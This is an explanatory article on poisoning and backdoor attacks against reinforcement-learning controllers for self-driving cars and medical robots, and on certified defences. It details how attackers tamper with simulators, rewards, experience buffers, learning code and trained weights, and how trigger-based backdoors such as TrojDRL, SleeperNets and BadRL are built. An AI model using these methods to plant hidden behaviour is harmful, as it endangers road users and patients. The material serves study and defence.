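# Corrupted training of reinforcement learning in medical robots and self-driving cars: safety risks and assurance methods

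## How reinforcement learning works and where its training can be corrupted

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and reward. The developer supplies a score for what happens, rather than the right move for each situation, and the program tries actions and shifts towards those that score higher. Researchers have trained programs this way to play video games, make simulated robots walk, handle objects with a robot hand and steer cars, mostly in simulation.

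The program learns only from the scores and the experience around them, so anyone who can alter either can change its behaviour. The alteration may make the controller worse at its job, or leave it working normally until a chosen signal appears, after which it becomes dangerous. Oprea, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, names medical robots and self-driving cars among the applications that need strong guarantees about the integrity of training.

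### A car at a junction

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent is the program that learns. For a self-driving car stopped at a junction while other cars cross in front of it, the state is everything relevant about the junction at one moment, such as the cars' positions and speeds. At each step the agent picks an action, here either "wait" or "go". The state then changes and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The developer might set the reward at −1 for each step of waiting, +10 for getting across and −100 for a collision.

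The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In deep RL, the focus of most attack research, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights.

Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over time with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

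Take γ = 0.9 and a car that waits three steps for a gap and then crosses safely.

| Step | Action | Reward | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | wait | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | wait | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | wait | −1 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | go | +10 | 0.729 | +7.29 |
| | | | Return | 4.58 |

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it under a given policy. If the gap always opens at step 3, the value of the starting state under the waiting policy is 4.58. If a car that goes at once collides one time in ten, the value of going at once is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, which is lower than the value of waiting.

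One can also compute value backwards, starting from the last state. Under the Bellman equation, the value of a state is the expected reward now plus γ times the value of the next state (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The last state in the table is worth 10, the one before it −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, then 6.2, then 4.58. Many learning algorithms build their estimates from this relation, so a false reward at one step also distorts the estimates for the states that lead up to it.

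A Markov decision process (MDP) is the formal description of the task, made up of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A real car's cameras and other sensors never capture the whole state. What they pick up is called an observation, and Wu and colleagues therefore prefer a version of the MDP that separates observations from states.

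If the collision penalty in this task is −40 instead of −100, going at once is worth 9 − 4 = 5, which is more than 4.58. An algorithm that works perfectly will then produce a car that pulls out immediately and crashes one time in ten. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines data poisoning in a similar way, as manipulation of training data that leads standard learning procedures to optimise an adversary's objective. In RL, poisoning covers deliberate changes to anything the agent learns from during training, including rewards.

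### Where the experience comes from

In online training, the agent repeatedly acts, records what happened and updates its policy. Some algorithms learn only from the current policy's recent experience, which they store temporarily in a rollout buffer. Others keep older experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, so a single false record can affect many updates.

In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience instead of its own trials. Some other policy, perhaps a human driver, collected that experience. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) notes that this is attractive for cars because nobody has to let a half-trained agent make unsafe moves. The drawback it notes is that the agent may learn little about situations outside the recordings. Offline RL also has a security weakness, because the agent collects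 no fresh experience that could contradict a false record.

Online training for cars and robots mostly happens in a simulator, where crashes do no harm and thousands of attempts can run at once. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that developers commonly rely on simulators or cloud services that somebody else built.

Unlike these methods, imitation learning starts from demonstrations instead of a reward. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Inverse RL first infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains the policy on it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats imitation learning as a separate setting from online and offline RL. The distinction matters because much of the evidence from physical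 robots comes from imitation learning. A robot trained by behaviour cloning has no reward for an attacker to falsify, only demonstrations. Experiments on such robots are relevant to RL to the extent that both learn from recorded pairs of observations and actions, but they cannot show how false rewards spread through value estimates.

### From simulator to finished weights

The simulator, the first stage of the training pipeline, receives an action and returns the next state. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues study an attack in which a developer builds an accurate simulator, alters it slightly and releases it for others to use. The attacker has no access to the victim's computers and does not know what task the victim will train an agent to do. The attacker usually cannot see the rewards either, because widely used robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet return only states, and the victim's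 own code computes the reward from them. The attacker can therefore alter only superficial details of the returned state and which action the simulator carries out when the agent chooses one. A cloud company that runs the simulation for a customer could make the same changes.

Someone with write access to the data passing from simulator to learner can insert a trigger into the observations. A trigger is a pattern, object or event that will later activate hidden behaviour. Demontis and colleagues note that when the experience comes from real roads, an attacker could add an object to the scene or introduce a vehicle that behaves in a chosen way. This requires physical presence but no computer access. The agent learns nothing from a trigger alone, because it brings no reward or penalty. The attacker must also alter the simulator's mechanics, the rewards or the stored record so that the agent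 benefits from a particular action when the trigger is present.

Rewards normally come from the developer's own code, so anyone who alters them is an insider, has broken into the training machine or has tampered with software that runs on it. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues distinguish write access to the rewards from read access. With write access, attackers can reward the agent directly for the action they want. Read access only shows them which actions lead to high returns in the task, which helps if they plan to alter something other than the rewards.

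After each episode (one complete attempt at the task), the agent's experience is stored in a buffer. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) calls tampering at this point an "outer-loop" attack. An outer-loop attacker can read the finished episode before choosing what to change, while an "inner-loop" attacker has to decide at every step, before seeing what follows. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) uses this advantage to change the actions recorded in the episode. For example, the attacker could take a record in which a car waited at a junction and then crossed safely, add the trigger to the observation and replace the action "wait" with "go". The learning algorithm cannot detect that the car never made that move.

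Two papers from the same research group differ on how much access an attacker needs to edit the experience buffer. *SleeperNets* treats it as equal to the access needed for step-by-step tampering, because both attacks assume that the attacker has infiltrated the machine where training runs. The 2026 simulator study describes buffer editing as more invasive, often requiring malware that can reach the machine's memory. I think the two positions are compatible, because the later study compares buffer editing with step-by-step tampering hidden inside a simulator that the victim downloaded. An attacker who edits the buffer can't hide there. Offline RL removes most of this obstacle, because the stored experience is a file that many people may handle before anyone trains on it.

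Attackers can also corrupt the learning code. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, replaced the rollout buffer of a standard RL implementation with a malicious copy. In their scenario, the attacker gets the altered component into a public repository and waits for developers to download it. They describe this as needing far less privilege than earlier attacks, and the attacker does not have to break into the developer's system. But once installed, the code runs inside the training process and can change observations and rewards there, so the developer has unknowingly given the attacker that access. Retraining from scratch does not help while the altered component stays in place, because every new policy learns from data that passes through it.

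The last target is the finished weights. Vyas and colleagues also altered trained policies directly, without using training data or rewards. They turned one neuron in each layer of the network into part of a switch that responds to the trigger. An attacker could do this to a published policy and upload the result under a nearly identical name. This plants hidden behaviour but isn't poisoning in the strict sense, because it changes nothing the agent learned from.

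Outsiders can therefore reach the start and end of the pipeline through a simulator, a library or a downloaded policy, but reaching the training run in between takes an insider or a break-in. Most published work assumes the attacker has access to the training run. For example, Vyas and colleagues compare five earlier backdoor attacks, all of which breach it. These results are good evidence of what corrupted training can do to a policy, but much weaker evidence of how likely an attacker is to gain that access.

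### What an attacker may be trying to achieve

The crudest aim is to lower performance. Demontis and colleagues describe work in which an attacker occasionally flips the sign of the reward in a chosen state, which disrupts learning without teaching a specific behaviour. At the junction, some safe crossings would earn −10, and the car might learn to wait at the line forever. A developer who checks the scores will probably notice and decide not to deploy the car, so the damage is mostly lost time and money.

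An attacker can instead install a chosen policy, so that the agent becomes competent at the wrong task. Demontis and colleagues give the example of rewards that teach a car to drive consistently on the wrong side of the road. The junction car with the −40 penalty is another example. *SleeperNets* calls these policy replacement attacks, and they need no trigger.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted before deployment, that appears only when the agent observes the trigger. In most of the research, the behaviour is one fixed move, the target action, which the agent takes whatever the consequences. In another example from Demontis and colleagues, a car might drive correctly except at a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it. Formally, the attacker makes the agent train on an altered MDP with extra states that contain the trigger. The attacker designs this MDP so that the best policy solves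 the original task in the ordinary states and takes the target action in the extra ones. The poisoning rate is the share of training steps that the attacker alters.

Some attacks fall between imposing a chosen policy and planting a backdoor. An attacker may corrupt behaviour only in certain natural situations, so that the car leaves roundabouts by the wrong exit but otherwise drives well. Demontis and colleagues put such attacks in a separate category. These faults are much easier to find in testing than backdoors, because any test route with a roundabout exposes the fault, while a backdoor stays hidden until the car encounters its trigger.

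### Attacks on finished policies, and honest mistakes

Deployment-time attacks manipulate the inputs of a finished policy, whose training may have been clean. For example, researchers have designed patterns painted on the road that make a simulated car leave its lane. *SleeperNets* notes that these attacks require heavy computation, that a disturbance that works on one observation often fails on the next, and that many disturbances need direct access to the sensors. Demontis and colleagues report attempts to create disturbances that work across many states. With a backdoor, the attacker does the difficult work during training and needs only a simple signal, fixed in advance, at deployment.

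When a car misreads a sign with a sticker on it, the sticker alone does not reveal whether someone planted that weakness during training or found one that honest training left behind. The distinction matters for defence because securing the training pipeline does nothing about the second kind. It also matters for reading the literature, because only three of the fourteen attacks on driving tasks that Demontis and colleagues tabulate corrupt training. They add that most of the attacks they surveyed have never been tested on an actual car.

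Developers can also corrupt training by accident. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews the reward functions in 19 published papers on RL for driving. Thirteen of the papers rewarded ideas about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane, when they should have measured outcomes. One reward function penalised lane changes, so a car trained on it would lose reward for changing lanes to move away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. These were research papers from 2021 and earlier, not products, but they show how easily competent people can miss a bad reward. A developer who types −40 by mistake produces the same dangerous junction car as an attacker who edits the reward file, but an attacker can choose the change that is hardest to notice.

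### Attack success rate and benign return

The attack success rate, one of two measures that recur throughout the research on backdoors, is how often the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present. It is the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states, where π⁺ is the backdoored policy, a⁺ is the target action and δ(s) is state s with the trigger added. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues measured it by running an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation in it and calculating the probability of the target action each time.

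That definition suits an agent that chooses from a short list of actions. Steering angles and the forces of a robot arm vary continuously, so an action would match the target exactly only by chance. For such tasks, the 2026 simulator study measures how far the agent's action is from the target.

Benign return is the return a backdoored agent earns when no trigger is present. *SleeperNets* divides it by a cleanly trained agent's return and caps the ratio at 100%. Formally, the attacker aims to minimize the difference in value between the two agents' policies on the original task.

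An attacker wants both the return and the attack's success rate to be high. Developers watch the return during training, and if it drops, they look for a bug, train again or discard the policy, so the backdoor never reaches a road or an operating theatre. If the success rate is low, the policy gets deployed but the trigger doesn't work reliably.

Results from *SleeperNets* show that an attack's success rate and the agent's return can each be misleading without the other. In a simulated highway merge, a restricted version of an earlier attack left the agent with 100% of its normal return, but the trigger produced the target action only 0.2% of the time. In a simulated racing task, another earlier attack, also in restricted form, reached 73% success but cut the return to 27% of normal, which a developer would notice. Rathbun and colleagues' method reached 100% success on both tasks, with 99%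 and 97% of the normal return. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

Neither metric measures harm. The success rate counts how often the agent picks an action, but an action such as "accelerate" is harmless on an empty road and lethal at a crossing. Adding the trigger to an ordinary episode also leaves out what happens after the first wrong move, when the car is somewhere it would not normally be. Benign return can hide rare crashes. In the junction example, suppose a car waits properly, but one crossing in a thousand ends in a collision. The expected reward at the last step falls from 10 to 9.89, and the return falls from 4.58 to 4.50. That is 98% of the normal return, which would count as good stealth in these experiments.

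## How much false reward changes a policy, and what learning methods can guarantee

The junction car trained with a collision penalty of −40 learned the wrong task without any trigger. The amount of false reward an attacker needs to get such a result depends on how far apart the true values of the actions are.

An attacker needs only a little false reward to change a learner's choice between two actions of nearly equal value, but needs more when the gap is larger. Suppose a car approaches a crossing where braking has a true value of 10 and continuing has a true value of 8, and the attacker wants it to continue. If false reward adds 1 to the value of continuing, the learner still brakes. Adding 2 produces a tie, and adding more than 2 makes the learner prefer continuing. If continuing meant a certain collision with a value of −100, the attacker would have to add more than 110.

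The false reward can also arrive after the decision. With γ = 0.9, a bonus three steps later counts for 0.729 of its size, so it has to exceed 2 ÷ 0.729 = 2.74. It must come in a state that the car reaches only by continuing, because a bonus that the car collects either way raises both values equally and doesn't affect the decision.

The total change to the rewards depends on how often the attacker has to alter them. Suppose the car passes this crossing 10,000 times during training and brakes on 200 of those passes. An attacker who adds 3 whenever the car continues alters 9,800 rewards, by a total of 29,400. Subtracting 3 whenever the car brakes also reverses the preference (7 for braking, 8 for continuing), but it alters only 200 rewards, by a total of 600. These alterations become less frequent as the car learns to brake less.

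### Target policy, margin and budget

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, turn this arithmetic into an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a target policy π†, which prescribes an action in every state, and looks for the cheapest alteration that makes π† the best policy by at least a margin ε:

ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε for every other policy π

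Here ρ is a policy's score in the altered task. When γ is below 1, the score is the return multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. The attacker wants a margin because a learner learns from limited experience and could miss a very small advantage.

The size of an attack on each state-action pair combines the change in reward and the change in transition probabilities, each with its own weight. The size of the whole attack can be either the sum over all pairs or the largest single value. The more realistic measure depends on what the developer would notice. A range check on rewards catches one absurd value but misses a small shift spread over thousands of records. For an agent that trains online, Rakhsha and colleagues use the average change per step and measure the attack's success by how rarely the agent departs from the target policy.

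Earlier attacks altered only rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues also let the attacker alter transitions, as a corrupted simulator would. Suppose the simulator adds a rear-end collision after a share p of the car's braking manoeuvres. The developer's unaltered reward code correctly assigns −100 to each collision, so braking is worth 10 − 110p on average. Once p exceeds 1 in 55, that is less than the 8 for continuing, and the car learns to continue.

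One analysis concludes that an attacker can teach any target policy under mild conditions. In its numerical simulations, altering rewards and transitions together was more efficient than altering either alone. The attacker knows the true rewards and transitions, but not the learning algorithm. The analysis also assumes that every policy keeps reaching every state, which is not true of real driving because a car that stays in its lane never visits the states on the pavement.

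### Tasks that resist cheap poisoning

If each pair of state and action had its own entry in a table of rewards, an attacker could lower one entry without changing the others. Most practical learners share parameters across states, so a false reward in one state also changes the estimates for others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows when this sharing blocks an attack in linear MDPs. In these, a list of numbers called features describes each pair of state and action, and the rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of those features.

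They call a task attackable if, for every "no-regret" learner, the total alteration grows more slowly than the number of training episodes T while the learner follows the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall from the best return shrinks to zero.

The test searches for false reward weights of bounded size that leave the reward for the target action unchanged and give that action the largest possible lead ε over its rivals:

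Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) + ε for every other action a

Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the target policy afterwards. The inequality must hold in every state that the target policy reaches. The task is attackable if and only if the largest ε is above zero. Standard software can compute this ε when there are finitely many states and actions.

With a positive lead, the attacker can use the same method as the attacker who penalised braking. Steps that follow the target policy need no change to their rewards, so the changes taper off as the learner moves towards that policy. Without a positive lead, the attacker has to keep changing rewards, and the total change grows at least in proportion to T.

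The features of a task can make it impossible to teach some policies with false rewards. Suppose a car can brake hard, brake gently or continue, and the features of gentle braking lie exactly halfway between those of the other two actions. If the reward is linear in the features, the reward for gentle braking is always the average of the other two rewards. It cannot exceed both, so no false reward of this form can make gentle braking the single best action. An attacker may still be able to teach the car to continue, so a developer would have to run the test for each dangerous policy.

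Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that their analysis includes two earlier results as special cases. Rangi and colleagues (2022) constructed a small task with a target that reward poisoning cannot reach, and the new test gives that target a lead of −0.1. Zhang and colleagues (2020) capped the change to any single reward at Δ and found a threshold, Δ₃, below which the attack is impossible. The new analysis gives the lead in that case as ε = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), which is negative when Δ is below the same threshold. In a one-step version of the braking example, where γ has no effect, an attacker who raises the reward for continuing by Δ and lowers the reward for braking by Δ gives continuing a lead of 2Δ − 2, so the threshold is 1.

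Calling a task "robust" here means only that at least one no-regret learner resists the attack. The proof uses a standard algorithm called LSVI-UCB, and a different learner on the same task might take less false reward to poison. On attackable tasks, an attacker without inside knowledge is not much worse off. Under a longer list of assumptions, such an attacker can estimate the task during training and poison the learner with a total amount of false reward that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the length of training. A training run 16 times as long therefore takes about 8 times as much false reward to poison.

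The experiments used three simulated control tasks: a two-dimensional running robot, a car that must climb a hill and a pendulum. The target policies made the robot run backwards, sent the car up the opposite hill and held the pendulum sideways. None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers first trained a network to produce a linear version of each. Different training runs gave versions that the test classed differently. Where it predicted that a small amount of false reward would be enough, the attacker reached the goal in 97% to 100% of versions. Where it predicted robustness, the attack failed in 88% to 93%. In the rest, the test had classed a vulnerable version as robust, which is the dangerous kind of error. The attacks ran on the linear versions, but the paper's conclusion claims accurate predictions for the original tasks. Its theory section warns that the guarantee may not carry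 over to them.

For a car or a medical robot, the larger doubt is whether a budget limits the attacker at all. It does if someone checks how far the rewards have drifted, or if each false reward takes separate effort, as when a person supplies ratings one at a time. Effort doesn't limit an attacker who edits the reward code, because one edit can change a million rewards.

### Assuming the worst about the observed reward

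A defender who sees only poisoned rewards can still infer something about the true rewards if the attacker changed them as little as necessary. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes that the attacker makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that puts the target policy ahead by a margin ε. The defender considers every reward function that such an attack would have turned into the observed one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across them.

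In an example task with one recurring situation, braking earns 10 and continuing earns 8. An attacker wants continuing to lead by a margin of 0.2. The smallest change that achieves this moves each reward by 1.1, lowering braking to 8.9 and raising continuing to 9.1. The defender sees a lead of exactly 0.2, as a minimal attack would produce, so the true rewards could be 8.9 + α for braking and 9.1 − α for continuing, for any α ≥ 0.

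If the car brakes with probability p, its average reward is 8.9p + 9.1(1 − p) + α(2p − 1). When p is below one half, a large α can make this arbitrarily low. When p is one half, the α term is zero and the average reward is 9.0 whatever the value of α. When p is above one half, the worst case is below 9.0, so the defence has the car brake half the time.

The defended policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least its score under the poisoned rewards. In the example, both are 9.0, compared with 8 for a car that trusts the false rewards and 10 for the best policy. Although 9.0 is midway between these scores, the car with the defended policy still ignores half of its reasons to brake.

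Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the method on a chain of four states. The best policy has a true score of 0.34, the attacker's policy −0.42 and the defended policy 0.03. (The caption swaps the labels on the attacker's two scores, but its comparison only makes sense if −0.42 is the true score.) The defence needs a finite task, known transitions, and either the attacker's margin or an upper limit on it. The comparison with the attacker's policy depends on a further condition. If that condition fails, the defence can do worse in the worst case than accepting the attacker's policy.

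An attacker can evade this defence by changing the rewards more than necessary. If the poisoned rewards are 7 for braking and 11 for continuing, the lead of 4 is far above any margin the defender expected, so a minimal attack within that margin could not have produced it. The defender concludes that the observed rewards are the true ones and continues every time.

### Learning from partly corrupted records

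Other methods assume only a limit on how many records the attacker can corrupt. Some of them modify least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the task and fits a linear model to the recorded rewards plus the estimated value of the next state. With ordinary least squares, a few extreme records can badly distort the fit. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that Zhang and colleagues (2021) built variants of this algorithm for offline RL and proved that they are robust with high probability in linear MDPs. They also proved that offline RL, which collects no fresh experience, is harder to protect than online RL.

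These guarantees bound how far the learned policy can fall behind the best possible one. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that nobody can compute the best possible policy in realistic tasks and that the bounds describe growth rates. A developer therefore cannot use them to calculate how far a particular braking controller could fall short of the best one.

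Practical algorithms for deep networks tend to lack guarantees. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that Implicit Q-Learning, a widely used offline algorithm, and a variant designed to resist corruption both lose much of their performance when trained on data with corrupted observations or with several parts corrupted at once. The paper proposes a training method that favors weights where small changes do little harm. This method raised scores on standard simulated tasks under both random and adversarial corruption, but a future attack may differ from those tested.

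### Voting among policies trained on separate data

A certificate is a proof that a stated amount of poisoning cannot change a policy's action or return beyond a bound. Wu, Li and colleagues presented COPA as the first method that computes certificates for offline RL under general poisoning. COPA divides the trajectories, each the record of one episode, into separate parts, trains a policy on each part and lets the policies vote on every action. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part based on its contents, so altering one trajectory cannot change where the others go.

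Suppose 50 policies vote 34 to 16 for braking. A false trajectory can spoil only the policy trained on its part, and the proof assumes that a spoiled policy votes however the attacker likes. If the attacker turns 8 votes, the result is 26 to 24 and the car still brakes. Turning 9 gives 25 to 25, which a fixed tie-breaking rule decides, and turning 10 reverses the outcome. The general formula is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

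where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. With t = 1 this gives ⌊17/2⌋ = 8.

K is the number of trajectories an attacker adds or removes. Replacing one counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the substitute to another. A certificate of 8 therefore covers only four replacements.

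The definition starts from a clean dataset, which a developer who suspects corruption doesn't have, but the argument also works starting from the suspect dataset. If the suspect data produce a vote of 34 to 16, any clean dataset within 8 changes of it would have produced the same winner. The same reasoning applies in every state, including one that contains a backdoor's trigger. The certificate doesn't show that the action is right. If clean data taught 34 policies the same mistake, the mistaken action would win the vote and receive the same certificate.

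Wu, Li and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games and a simple highway driving simulator. The table gives their results for 50 policies trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm.

| Task | Return, ordinary training | Return, 50-policy vote | Average K per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | 12.0 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| Breakout (bat and ball) | 97.6 | 60.3 | 2.1 |
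| Highway driving | 28.9 | 29.1 | 7.2 |

Voting did not measurably reduce the driving agent's performance. However, the driving task was easy in one respect, because the policy received the positions and speeds of all vehicles as numbers and did not have to interpret camera images. The Breakout returns vary so much between runs that the size of the loss there is uncertain. The averages also obscure the moments that matter most, because the policies are likely to split when the decision is hard, and K is zero when they split evenly.

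To strengthen those moments, Wu, Li and colleagues also tried adding up votes over several recent steps. In their example, six policies split 3 to 3 at the current step, but the count over the last seven steps is 36 to 6, which raises the certificate from 0 to 2. Pooling votes helps only if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. It changes often in the driving simulator, where pooling over four steps cut the return from 29.1 to 13.4.

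A second kind of certificate bounds the reward for a whole episode. The algorithm follows every action that the attacker could force at each step and takes the worst outcome as the bound. This works only in an environment without randomness, and the number of branches grows so quickly that the researchers stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. The unpoisoned agent scored only 2 points in those 75 steps of Breakout. They covered the driving task in full because its episodes last only 30 steps.

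Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies cannot tolerate more than 25 changes, however large the dataset is. The Freeway dataset held 121,892 trajectories, so the best possible certificate covers about 0.02% of it. A developer can train more policies, but each then learns from less data. Running them all is also slow. The version that pools a varying number of steps took 79 seconds to finish a Freeway episode, compared with 2.5 seconds for a single policy.

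Wu, Li and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the attacker can change many trajectories or the training algorithm. Vyas and colleagues built a malicious rollout buffer, and a similar component in offline training code would corrupt all 50 policies at once. If all the recordings come from one altered simulator, every part of the data is false, and the policies vote unanimously because they all learned from the same false source.

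Later papers apply the idea to related problems. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with agents that learn at separate sites and send their updates to a central server. Its method splits the agents into five groups, trains one policy per group and combines the policies' actions. If three groups contain corrupted agents, most of the policies could be corrupted. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses knowledge of the networks' internals to calculate how much false labels can change an ensemble, whereas COPA counts every policy the attacker touches as corrupted. However, the 2026 paper covers only false labels, and an RL dataset can also contain false states, actions and rewards.

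Voting among models may resist poisoning better in practice than its certificates guarantee. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that altered 10% of a small language model's preference data to plant a chosen topic in its output. The attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model and less than 3% of the time against a vote of 20 models. Altering that much data would normally affect all 20 parts of the training set, so a certificate that only counts untouched parts would guarantee nothing. The result may not hold for a car, where one wrong action may be enough to cause harm.

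### Adding noise during training

Liu and colleagues obtain certificates by using differential privacy rather than dividing the data into voting blocs. Differential privacy was originally designed for publishing statistics from a database without revealing whether any one person's record was in it. In learning, it limits how much each record can contribute to an update and adds random noise, so a few false records, whether added or altered, can only slightly shift the probability of any outcome.

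For returns between 0 and b, the guarantee is

return after poisoning ≥ e^(−c) × (clean return − bδ)

where c grows with the number of poisoned records and with how little noise the training uses, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, the guaranteed return falls to half when c reaches 0.69. The method also certifies single actions. It trains 50 policies with independent noise and checks whether the favourite action's share of the votes is large enough to stay ahead after the worst shift. With a 90% to 10% split, for example, the favourite survives up to c = 1.1.

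Liu and colleagues compared their method with COPA on the same two Atari games. These are the DQN results, where "tolerated" is the average number of trajectories that can be poisoned without changing the action.

| Game | Method | Return on clean data | Tolerated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | no noise | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway | noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
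| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| Breakout | no noise | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout | noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |

At a similar return, noise beats voting by a wide margin in Freeway but only slightly in Breakout. The two papers also count an altered trajectory differently, as one change in Liu and colleagues' paper and as two in COPA. Noise can also reduce the return. With another learning algorithm, C51, the highest noise level cut the Breakout return from 389 to 103.

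The paper's headline comparison needs correcting because its two percentages appear to refer to datasets of different sizes. It reports that the method keeps at least half the return in Freeway with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900. The Freeway dataset in this study had 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is about 70, but 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory. The smaller percentage appears to refer to COPA's original dataset of 121,892 trajectories, where it is about 10. In absolute numbers, the improvement is then about sevenfold.

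Liu and colleagues also certified the return of a simulated running robot whose joint forces vary continuously, which COPA cannot do. Noise lowered the robot's return from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise level. But the certificate for single actions covers only choices from a fixed list, so for a steering angle or the force of a surgical arm, the method can guarantee something about the average return but not about the action taken at a given moment.

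That average covers the randomness of training as well as of the task, so it gives no guarantee for whichever one of the 50 policies a developer installs. A policy can also keep half its return and still be dangerous. The junction car from the previous section earned 4.58 when it always crossed safely, and it would still earn half of that, 2.29, if it crashed on one crossing in 35.

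## Backdoors planted through rewards and stored experience

False rewards that teach a car to continue when it should brake affect every crossing, including those on the developer's test route. An attacker who wants a backdoor has to confine the change to observations that contain the trigger, and so has two objectives in a single training run. Rathbun and colleagues define them as follows:

Attack success: maximise the average of π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)) over states s

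Stealth: minimise the average of |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)| over states s

As before, π⁺ is the backdoored policy, a⁺ is the target action, and δ(s) is state s with the trigger added. V(s; π) is the value of state s in the original task under the cleanly trained policy π. An attack is stealthy if the backdoored policy earns a normal return when the trigger is absent.

In these attacks, the attacker can only alter some of the records the agent learns from, and can't write π⁺ directly. The difficult part is choosing the reward for an observation that contains the trigger.

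### A fixed reward for the target action

Kiourti and colleagues gave an early answer in *TrojDRL* (2019). Their attacker adds the trigger to a few observations during training and replaces the reward at those steps with +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does anything else. For a general size c, the rule is:

reward in a triggered state = +c for the target action, −c for any other action

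A "weak" attacker changes only observations and rewards, while a "strong" attacker can also force the agent to take the target action at some of these steps, so that the agent encounters the bonus more often. Kiourti and colleagues attacked agents on six Atari games and altered 0.025% of the training states.

The weakness of a fixed bonus is that it has to outweigh everything the agent gives up later by taking the target action. Rathbun and colleagues prove that no fixed c is enough for every task. In their example, the target action ends the episode, while the alternative leads to a state where the agent earns c at every step forever. With the trigger present at the start, the target action is worth c. The alternative costs c immediately and then earns c per step, which is worth −c + γc/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 this is −c + 9c = 8c, so the agent ignores the trigger. (The published proof counts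 the first of these later rewards one step early, which puts the failure threshold at γ = 1/2 instead of 2/3. The conclusion is the same.)

Raising c never helps in this example because the task's own rewards grow with it. An attacker targeting one particular task could choose a large enough c, but a large bonus can spoil the agent's normal behaviour. Suppose two routes lead to a finish with reward r. The fast route passes through one state before the finish and the slow route passes through two. The attacker adds the trigger to each of these states with probability β, and an agent that has learned the backdoor receives c each time the trigger appears.

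fast route = γβc + γ²r

slow route = γβc + γ²βc + γ³r

The slow route is worth more whenever βc > (1 − γ)r. Rathbun and colleagues set r equal to c, which reduces the condition to γ > 1 − β. If γ = 0.9, finishing is worth r = 10 and one state in 100 contains the trigger (β = 0.01), the agent starts taking the slow route once c exceeds 100. It does so even on clean runs, because the slow route is already worth more before any trigger appears. The attacker therefore needs a c large enough to control the agent's behaviour in triggered states but small enough not to change it in other states, and for some tasks no such value exists.

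Cui, Han and colleagues (2024), in *BadRL*, kept the fixed reward and looked for ways to alter fewer steps. Their attacker uses a simulator of the task to estimate how much the target action costs in each state:

attack value of s = Q*(s, best action) − Q*(s, a⁺)

Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The attacker poisons only the states with the highest attack values. For a car with the target action "go", these would be junctions with crossing traffic rather than empty roads. Cui and colleagues also tune the trigger pattern so that learning the backdoor and learning the task push the network's weights in similar directions. This makes the agent less likely to forget the backdoor while it trains on clean steps.

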